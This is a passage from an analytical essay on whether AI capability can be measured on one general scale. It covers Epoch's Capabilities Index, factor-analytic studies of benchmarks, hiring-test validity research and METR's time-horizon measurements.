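Epoch turns the common dimension into a published number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 0.5. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases.

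Solving for capability gives

C_m = D_b + (1/α_b) ln(s / (1 − s)),

where s is the score. Suppose one model scores 88% on a benchmark with α = 1, and another scores 27%. The first is ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 1.99 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and the second is 0.99 units below it. They are about three units apart, whatever the difficulty is, because D_b cancels. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only one and a half units apart.

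The equation also links models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that model A scores 27% on test X, model B scores 88% on X and 27% on a harder test Y, model C scores 50% on Y, and all slopes are 1. B is three units above A and C is one unit above B, so C is four units above A and should score about 95% on X. If C scored 60% instead, no single set of capability numbers could fit all the results, so a test like this can refute the assumption of one dimension.

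The slopes and difficulties are unknown too, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on the paper's scale. Epoch AI later set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

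Epoch AI's current index draws on 59 benchmarks, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Top scores of 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index don't contradict a single capability number, because the equation can assign a higher difficulty to the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A contradiction would arise if one model beat another on GDPval but lost to it on the Remote Labor Index, by more than noise could explain.

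Such reversals occur. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The equation still fit well overall, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, although it had been fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe AI capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity.

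Epoch's general index still depends on how tasks are weighted, the same problem that leaves an average over all tasks undefined. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its influence without adding any new information about the models. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which would be redundant if users could get all the information they wanted from the general index.

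### One ability, or many that rise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these correlations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities and improving one does not improve the others, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that do many things. In either world, the first principal component would have positive weights on every test.

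AI history contains examples that resemble each. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word in web text began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

In the deep world, a high index score is a reason to expect success at an untested task, even an obscure one that no developer has thought about. In the contingent world, it is a reason only if the task is of a kind developers have chosen to train for. Handling invoices probably is, but deciphering a parish's nineteenth-century burial registers may not be.

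Training experiments would be the most direct way to distinguish the two readings. A developer could take several copies of one model, train each on a different subject, and test all of them on every subject. If training on chemistry also improved legal drafting, that would favour the deep reading, whereas improvement only in the trained subject would favour the contingent one. Outsiders could try Epoch's proposal to find an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and see whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual benchmarks.

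Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy investment in training data for particular industries, which would be an odd use of money if one ability governed everything. This evidence isn't decisive, because training on such data may also improve performance on other tasks.

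The two worlds are extremes, and models could easily have a handful of broad abilities instead. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of creativity, is weak evidence for this. Across 83 models and six creative domains, a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance, and it remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Creativity in these models seems to be partly separate from reasoning but general across the six domains.

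### Removing the effects of age and size

Correlations between benchmarks may come partly from newer models being better at everything. To check this, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks. He predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, but the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that score higher than their release date predicts on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others.

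Zhu made a similar adjustment with 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The leading factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the adjustment might have made no difference or removed close to half of the factor's share.

Such adjustments can remove too much. Newer models are better, and if some general improvement made them better at everything, adjusting for date removes the effect under investigation. The adjusted figures are right for a buyer comparing models of the same age, but they may understate how general AI progress has been. They are also consistent with the contingent reading, since a rich and competent developer could be ahead on every separate ability at once.

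The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker than the evidence for the general factor itself. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the difference to companies' designs diverging, but seven models are very few, and benchmark saturation could also explain it. As an old benchmark saturates, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between models, which would lower the correlations even if no abilities had diverged. For the period after September 2024, he had only four models, too few for a statistical test. In every analysis he could test, the second component was no larger than shuffled data would produce.

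Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and the average correlation across all ten was −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce nearly this average. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so after its removal each model's five leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable scores that sum to zero have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even when nothing trades off. The average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the pattern among the pairs may still be meaningful, since competition mathematics and hard science questions stayed positively correlated at 0.59.

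In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles and language questions. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns concludes that it is best explained as a proxy for size. In his preferred statistical model, which includes size explicitly and allows for S-shaped curves, no single factor dominates, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14%.

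His own comparisons weaken this conclusion. When he allowed for S-shaped curves but left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when he included it. Allowing for the curves therefore split the dominant factor, and controlling for size added almost nothing. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variation in that factor. His preferred model predicted unseen tasks somewhat better than a method based on principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

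Even a perfect correlation between the factor and model size would not show that general capability is an illusion. If making a model larger makes it better at nearly everything, then size is a cause of general capability. Similarly, a child's age predicts height, vocabulary and running speed because children grow and learn as they get older. The correlation with size does rule out treating the factor as a newly discovered hidden faculty, like the "mental energy" that early psychologists proposed for people.

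### One factor or three

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how many dimensions there are. Kearns recounts that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, in the scores of 29 language models. A year later, Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models. They could not fit a structure that grouped the tests by the abilities psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but a general factor with one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge did fit.

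The three-factor and one-factor results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Three correlated factors can sit below a general one, and many psychologists describe human abilities this way. Burnell and colleagues also had only 29 models, too few for their analysis to reach the usual standards of fit.

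| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions kept | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% |
| Kearns, standard analysis | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% |
| Krakauer, unadjusted | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Zhu, unadjusted | 96 | 12 | 1 | 74.5% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of only the variance the tests have in common. Zhu kept one dimension but extracted three to calculate its share, because a single factor would account for all of the common variance by definition.

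The number of dimensions found depends heavily on the rule for keeping them. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is larger than random data would produce. Twelve tests give 12 units of variance, and the first component accounted for 9.5, leaving about 2.5 for the other eleven. The second component had 0.91 but needed more than 1.57 to be kept. Zhu attributes this partly to the small sample, but testing more models would lower the threshold only towards 1, so a component of that size would still fail. This rule can therefore miss real but smaller components when the first is strong. Zhu reports that another team, using a laxer rule, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models.

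A single factor may also reflect a lack of variety in the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. It interpreted this both as strong evidence for a general capability and as a limitation of current evaluation, in which many benchmarks measure the same thing. Analysing more benchmarks of the same sort cannot settle which interpretation is better.

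### Whether the scale has equal steps

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis accepts that one axis summarises benchmark results fairly well. His main objection is to the numbers along it. In the ECI equation, the distance between two models depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. On that curve, a rise from 65% to 88% is a gain of 1.37 units, while a rise from 27% to 50% is a gain of 0.99. On a straight line, the two gains would be equal. The data barely help to choose between the two shapes, because a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted Ho and colleagues' scores about as well (R² values of 0.864 and 0.868).

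So there is little basis for Epoch's claim that a ten-point rise should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The order of the models is much better supported. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between the index and the models' ranks on it, and he grants that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. People could tell that boiling water was hotter than a bath long before they had a scale with equal degrees. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different intermediate readings, but that was no reason to doubt that things have temperatures. Physicists eventually found a theory that defined equal steps. Lewis thinks AI researchers might do the same one day, but he doesn't expect it soon.

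He also objects that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. A benchmark is useful to developers if it separates current models, so the index partly reflects what benchmark makers found interesting. Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of leading models grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. Lewis points out that many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, as developers were releasing models specialised in reasoning. On average, the slopes of these newer benchmarks are about one and a half times as steep as those of older ones. If the tests shifted towards what the new models did best, some of the acceleration could be due to the change in tests.

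The equation estimates each benchmark's slope separately to account for this. But it can distinguish faster progress from more sensitive tests only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which nobody has established. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since steeper benchmarks and a real acceleration could have arrived together. The objection is a good reason to be careful about rates of progress, but a weaker reason to doubt that a common dimension exists, because tests that separate current models at mathematics mostly rank them much as coding tests do, when they could have ranked them quite differently.

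### What is left of the sceptical claim

Performance on one kind of task correlates with performance on others, so the claim that there is nothing general to measure is wrong if it means that they are unrelated. A narrower version of Roitblat's suspicion that general intelligence may not suit a single scale is still tenable, because the correlations don't show that a single ability causes them or that equal differences in score on such a scale would represent equal differences in capability.

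The finite-test-set argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody can draw conclusions about untested tasks without a list to sample from. Zhu tested this fairly directly by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting models' scores on it from the rest. The hidden benchmarks were GDPval and three tests of software or customer-service agents. Release date and model size alone accounted for 46% of the variation. A simple average of the eleven other benchmarks accounted for 77%, even though those eleven were not a random sample of anything. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, which suggests that the average leaves out something real but small. However, the gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

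The test was easy in one respect, because the eleven benchmarks included the other three work-related ones, and Zhu did not try hiding all four together. Developers also watch benchmarks and may train for them. The result is therefore consistent with both the deep and the contingent readings.

The typical error was about 0.47 standard deviations, which is also large for anyone with a pass mark. If models' success rates on a job had a standard deviation of 15 points, the prediction would typically be off by about 7. The document firm's system was only 4 points above its pass mark, so the firm could not have used a prediction from general scores to decide whether to deploy it.

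A general factor also describes differences within a population, in this case language models that companies have built in broadly similar ways. Lewis suggests that the index works because these models resemble each other, and that it would be much less informative about people who took the same benchmarks. It might be equally uninformative about a new kind of AI system. AlphaGo would have scored close to zero on nearly every test in the index, and those scores would not have shown how well it played Go.

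## The same dispute in hiring: job-specific tests and general ability

Employers and psychologists argued about general and specific measures long before there were AI systems to test. An employer could give applicants a test of general mental ability or one built around the job. Psychologists could compare both kinds of test with how well people did at work, whereas AI researchers mostly compare benchmarks with one another.

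### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company confined Black workers at its Dan River power station in North Carolina to a single department, Labor. Even the best-paid job there earned less than the worst-paid job in any other operating department. On 2 July 1965, the day a federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began to require new employees in every department except Labor to pass two aptitude tests and have a high school diploma. One test was the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which is meant to measure general intelligence, and the other covered mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

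Black employees sued, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The company had never properly studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. A vice-president testified only that the company expected them to improve the workforce in general. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule were doing satisfactory work and winning promotions without diplomas. The Court held that if a requirement disproportionately excludes Black applicants, the employer must show that it is related to the job, whatever the employer's intentions. It said that tests "must measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

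The ruling gave legal force to something like the practical reply, that decisions need specific measures. But the Court neither denied that general intelligence exists nor banned tests of it. If Duke Power had shown that Wonderlic scores predicted who would do well in its coal-handling jobs, it could have kept using the test.

In 1978, four federal agencies turned the principle into a procedure in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", regulators generally look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. In an earlier case that the Court cited, 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included both of Duke Power's, while 6% of Black candidates passed, about a tenth of the white rate.

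An employer whose test has such an effect can defend it with evidence that scores correlate with job performance, that the test is a sample of the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job demands. Any such study should start with a review of information about the job, much as the document firm had to establish what its work was before testing a system on it. Many workplaces employ too few people in any one job for a useful study, so the guidelines also let employers group jobs with substantially the same major work behaviours to get a large enough sample.

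### McClelland's case for testing competence

The Harvard psychologist David McClelland went further than the Court in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973). He argued that researchers had checked intelligence tests almost entirely against success at school, and that the evidence linking them to success elsewhere was weak. Where test scores did correlate with success at work, he argued that social class might explain both. He proposed studying what successful people do and testing samples of it, which he called criterion sampling. A driving test works this way, since the examiner watches the candidate drive.

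The point about social class matters less to an employer who only wants to predict performance. If people from richer families score higher on tests and also do better at work, test scores will predict performance even if ability contributes nothing. But the scores could fail to predict performance among applicants from similar backgrounds, and an employer who relied on them would be selecting partly by class.

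McClelland's article was very influential, but Barrett and Depinet (1991), in *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence*, found only limited support for its main claims. By then, other psychologists had gathered far more evidence that general ability tests predict job performance.

### Why a test seemed to work in one plant and not in the next

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought that a test's validity was specific to each workplace. They had seen the same test correlate well with performance in one plant and hardly at all in another, even when the jobs looked identical. They concluded that the workplaces must differ in some way that job analysis couldn't detect, so each employer needed its own study.

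From 1977 on, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation came from small samples. Suppose test scores correlate at exactly 0.25 with supervisors' ratings in every workplace, and each workplace runs its own study.

| People in each study | Range containing 95% of results | Studies finding a statistically significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.12 to 0.56 | 26% |
| 75 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 58% |
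| 146 | 0.09 to 0.40 | 86% |

With 75 people per study, one plant could easily report 0.42 and another 0.05. Their managers would look for a difference between the plants, but there would be none. About four in ten plants would conclude that the test had no demonstrable value.

Schmidt and Hunter's remedy was to calculate how much variation chance alone should produce and subtract it from the variation observed. For a correlation r in a sample of n people, the standard deviation due to chance is about

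(1 − r²) / √(n − 1),

or 0.109 for r = 0.25 and n = 75. If the results of many such studies had a standard deviation of 0.13, chance would account for 0.109² / 0.13², or about 70% of the variance. The true correlations would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Differences between studies in how reliably supervisors rated people, and in how varied the workers were, would explain some of what remained.

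The sample sizes in the table are realistic. The US Employment Service ran more than 700 studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery, averaging 75 people in the earlier set and 146 in the later one. Schmidt and Hunter concluded from evidence of this kind that general ability predicts performance across jobs and workplaces, which is called validity generalisation. If so, an employer could rely on studies done elsewhere.

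### The 1998 estimates and their revision

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, which became the standard reference, reported a correlation with job performance of 0.51 for general ability tests and 0.54 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; in print 2022) lowered both figures substantially.

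| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The old figure of 0.51 for general ability started from an observed correlation of 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. These ratings are an unreliable measure of performance, which weakens the correlation. Hunter estimated their reliability at 0.60 and corrected for it by dividing 0.28 by √0.60, which gives 0.36. He then raised this to 0.51 to correct for range restriction. People who have been hired tend to be more alike than the applicants were, so a correlation among employees understates how well the test would distinguish between applicants.

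Sackett and colleagues objected to the size of the last step. About 80% of the studies behind it had tested people who already had the job, and employers had not used the test scores to hire any of the people studied. Suppose employers hired on some other method, whose scores correlate at r with the test. If hiring cuts the standard deviation of scores on that method from 1 to s, the standard deviation of the test scores falls from 1 to

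√(1 − r²(1 − s²)).

Hiring the best half of applicants makes s about 0.6. With r = 0.5, roughly the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods, the spread of test scores falls only to 0.92. Hunter's correction assumed it had fallen to 0.67. If employers hire the best half, a fall that large requires a hiring method that correlates at about 0.93 with the test, which would make it nearly the same test. In 264 later studies of the same battery, the spread was 0.94.

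Dropping this correction accounts for three quarters of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31. The rest came from adding later American and European studies and from including jobs of every complexity, whereas the old figure covered only medium-complexity jobs. The estimate for work samples fell because Sackett and colleagues replaced a 1974 narrative review with a newer analysis of 54 studies.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the decision to leave studies of existing employees uncorrected for range restriction. The true figure for general ability may well be above 0.31, but correcting every method equally would change the ranking little. Sackett and colleagues tried such a correction, assuming that employers had hired the top 5% on a method correlating at 0.5 with each test. The estimate for general ability rose to 0.34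 and the one for structured interviews to 0.45. To show that general ability still ranks first, critics would need evidence that range restriction had lowered its estimate much more than the one for interviews. Critics also object that supervisors' ratings may miss job knowledge, which general ability helps people acquire.

More recent data point to a lower figure. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, analysed 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for unreliable ratings. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.42 for structured interviews, which comes largely from older studies and might also fall if researchers looked only at recent ones.

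### What general ability still predicts

A correlation of 0.31 is modest. If test scores and job performance follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two random applicants will be the better worker about 60% of the time. The figure is 64% for structured interviews, which have a correlation of 0.42, and would be 67% at 0.51, so none of these methods can reliably predict who will do a job well.

General ability predicts performance across a wide range of jobs, which counts against McClelland's doubts about its relevance outside school. His advice to sample the work itself has held up better, since work samples and job-knowledge tests predict performance at least as well as general ability. Job-knowledge tests offer the clearest evidence that a test's relevance to the job matters. Sackett and colleagues describe an earlier review of 164 studies, some of which used knowledge tests for the wrong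 job, such as mechanical aptitude tests for stenographers. The average observed correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.22 across all the studies and 0.31 in the 59 that used a test for the right job. If the studies were of similar size, the others averaged about 0.17. Knowledge of the wrong subject therefore still predicted performance a little, probably because learning any subject draws on general ability.

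A test that resembles the job is not necessarily a good predictor. Assessment centres, which put candidates through simulated work exercises, came out at 0.29, slightly below general ability. Structured interviews have the highest average in the table but also vary most between settings, so an employer can't assume that its own will do as well as the average.

The revised figures also give some support to the old belief in local studies. After removing chance variation, the validity of general ability tests still has a standard deviation of 0.14 across settings, or about 0.11 before correcting for unreliable ratings. The 0.11 figure is about as large as the sampling error in a study of 75 people, so a firm that had run a study of that size would do best to give its own result and the average from elsewhere roughly equal weight.

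The choice of test also affects who gets hired, as it did at Duke Power. Sackett and colleagues report an average gap between Black and white test-takers of 0.79 standard deviations on general ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. Suppose that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and that an employer accepts everyone who scores above the white median. Black applicants would then pass the ability test at 43% of the white rate, far below the four-fifths line, and the interview at about 82%. An employer will therefore find a general test harder to justify if a structured interview would predict performance better and exclude fewer Black applicants.

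### How far the comparison extends to AI

The hiring studies show that a general measure can predict performance across jobs, while good tests for a particular job predict performance in that job at least as well. Both sides of the dispute over AI measurement could therefore be partly right, though the correlations themselves don't apply to AI systems.

People share a biology but differ from one another largely independently. The two sets of Employment Service studies covered about 77,000 workers, while the largest AI study of well-known commercial models covered fewer than 200 models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies. Closely related models provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, 96 model configurations in families of six, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, would give an average about as precise as one from 19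 independent models.

Applicants can practise for the Wonderlic, but AI developers can go further and train a model on material resembling a benchmark. A high score may then no longer indicate the abilities it used to accompany. A correlation found in last year's models might therefore not hold for this year's, even if the sample was very large.

Another difference is that the hiring studies compared test scores with supervisors' judgements of real work, even if those judgements were unreliable. The strong correlations in AI are between one benchmark and another, and benchmarks can share features, such as clear instructions and checkable answers, that much paid work lacks. If psychologists had only correlated ability tests with other written tests, they would have overestimated how well ability predicts job performance.

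Some differences between hiring people and choosing an AI system strengthen the case for job-specific testing of AI. An employer can't ask every applicant to do a month's work before hiring anyone, and a short ability test is a cheap substitute. The document firm, however, could run its AI system on 400 real documents and pay only for the marking. Other differences weaken the case. A person who passes a bookkeeping test almost certainly also understands that an invoice addressed to another company shouldn't be paid. Employers don't test for such background competence because nearly everyone they might hire has it, but they may have to test an AI system for it.

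A general test is most useful to an employer who doesn't yet know which job a recruit will end up doing. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a company could test for abilities beyond the first job if it showed a business need to select people for later promotion, because Duke Power had not shown such a need.

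## What forecasting loses without a general measure

Someone forecasting AI progress is like an employer who doesn't yet know which job a recruit will do. The tasks that matter in 2030 may include some that nobody tests today, and today's tests may be useless by then. A general measure of capability could join results from old and new benchmarks into one long series, support predictions about domains with little or no data, and show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Domain tests can also do some of this, but they are better suited to some of these uses than to others.

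### Joining tests as they saturate

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in June 2026 and cut the tier to 43. The corrections affected 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. But even if the early system had lost 42% of the points it would otherwise have earned to these errors, its corrected score should still have been under 9%.

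If the log-odds of success rose steadily over those 14 months, the score climbed from 10% to 90% in about nine of them. Outside that period, the benchmark could hardly distinguish between leading models. A harder replacement will start with low scores, which could look like a setback even if models are improving as fast as ever.

Ho and colleagues built their index to solve this problem, linking tests through the models they have in common. No single test could distinguish between models across the same range. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable, and the much later o1 and o3 would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On the combined scale, Ho and colleagues found that leading models had improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between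 GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Joining tests into one series requires a common scale, but the scale needn't be general. Mathematics tests could form their own series, and Epoch already publishes an index of that kind. The drawback is that a single domain has less data. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and a mathematics-only series would lose many more models under that rule.

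Pooling doesn't help with the newest tests either, because scores reveal little about a test's difficulty when nearly every model scores close to zero. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond any existing model, but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty. One of those benchmarks, FrontierMath Tier 4, stayed beyond models' reach for less than another year.

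### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, joins tests in a different way, by giving each task a length, which is the working time a skilled human needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

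To find it, METR hires professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length, t. Where it can't get reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI system on each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the probability of success, p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Better systems have a higher α, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

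METR's average β is roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that rate, a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about five times shorter than its 50% horizon, and reaches 90%, the document firm's pass mark, on tasks nearly 13 times shorter. A system with a 16-hour horizon would therefore reach 90% only on tasks of about an hour and a quarter or less.

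These conversions depend on the shape of the curve. If a task is a chain of steps and any step can fail, success should fall exponentially with length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it.

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Even within the suite, a task's length is an imperfect guide to whether a system will succeed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On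 tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Many people nonetheless read the horizon as a measure of AI in general. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recounts that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped inspire calls for slower AI development. Kwa and colleagues had reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. They predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, provided the results carried over to real software work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises human time as a "common currency" for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring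 something real.

Time horizons differ greatly between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to other benchmarks. In programming, competition mathematics and science questions, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its ordinary interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double.

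A forecaster who knew only that a domain was 50 times behind software could calculate that it needed 5.6 doublings to reach software's current level, but not how long that would take. It would take less than two years at four months a doubling, but more than nine at Tesla's rate. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives examples of AI doing both worse and better than human task times would suggest. AI systems succeeded at a little over 40% of computer tasks that typically took people under two minutes, yet they could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

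In some domains, a time horizon makes no sense. METR found that a video's length hardly affected how well models answered questions about it, so a fitted horizon would have been an extrapolation from an almost flat line. METR therefore left video out of its main analysis.

The horizon measure has also saturated. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It added that warning in May 2026, when it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more. *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026) projects when agents will manage tasks as long as a working year of 2,000 hours, but it leaves out models above the 16-hour limit. A working year is about seven doublings beyond 16 hours, which would take 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 49 months if it doubles every seven.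 METR's present tasks can't show which rate the models of 2026 are following.

Longer tasks might not solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data with a flexible curve in place of the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's approach, mostly for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason tasks longer than a day should follow the same line.

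They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on METR's own tasks than of time horizons in hours.

### Predicting a domain with little or no data

Ho and colleagues checked whether their general index could predict METR's horizons. They fitted a line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of METR's models, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85.

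Single benchmarks usually did worse than the index. Only 18 of the 38 had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. Six benchmarks beat the index, none with more than 13 models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though it tests software engineering, as METR mostly does. A benchmark on the right subject can still predict poorly if it has few models or covers too narrow a range of ability.

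If horizons varied between models with a standard deviation of three doublings, the index would typically miss by a factor of 2.2 and the median benchmark by a factor of 3.6. At four months a doubling, those errors equal about five and seven months of progress. The index's advantage is real, but the test was fairly easy. With a random split, the line can be fitted to models released around the same time as the ones used to test it, whereas a forecaster has to predict models that don't exist yet.

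Ho and colleagues also made such a forecast. They extended their trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They caution that slower growth in computing power, or AI systems speeding up AI research, could break the trend.

The index can't predict a score in a domain with no data. A forecaster also needs to know how hard the new test is and how steeply scores on it rise with capability, and both have to be estimated from data in that domain. Without them, the index can suggest which of two models will do better, but not whether either will do well.

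A single early result isn't enough for a forecast either. If leading models improved by 0.55 units a year after the 5% score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the predicted score 14 months later would be 41% with a slope of 4 in the index's equation and 90% with a slope of 8. Estimating the slope requires scores from at least two models of different ability. So a general trend can supply the rate of improvement, but a few tests in the domain are still needed.

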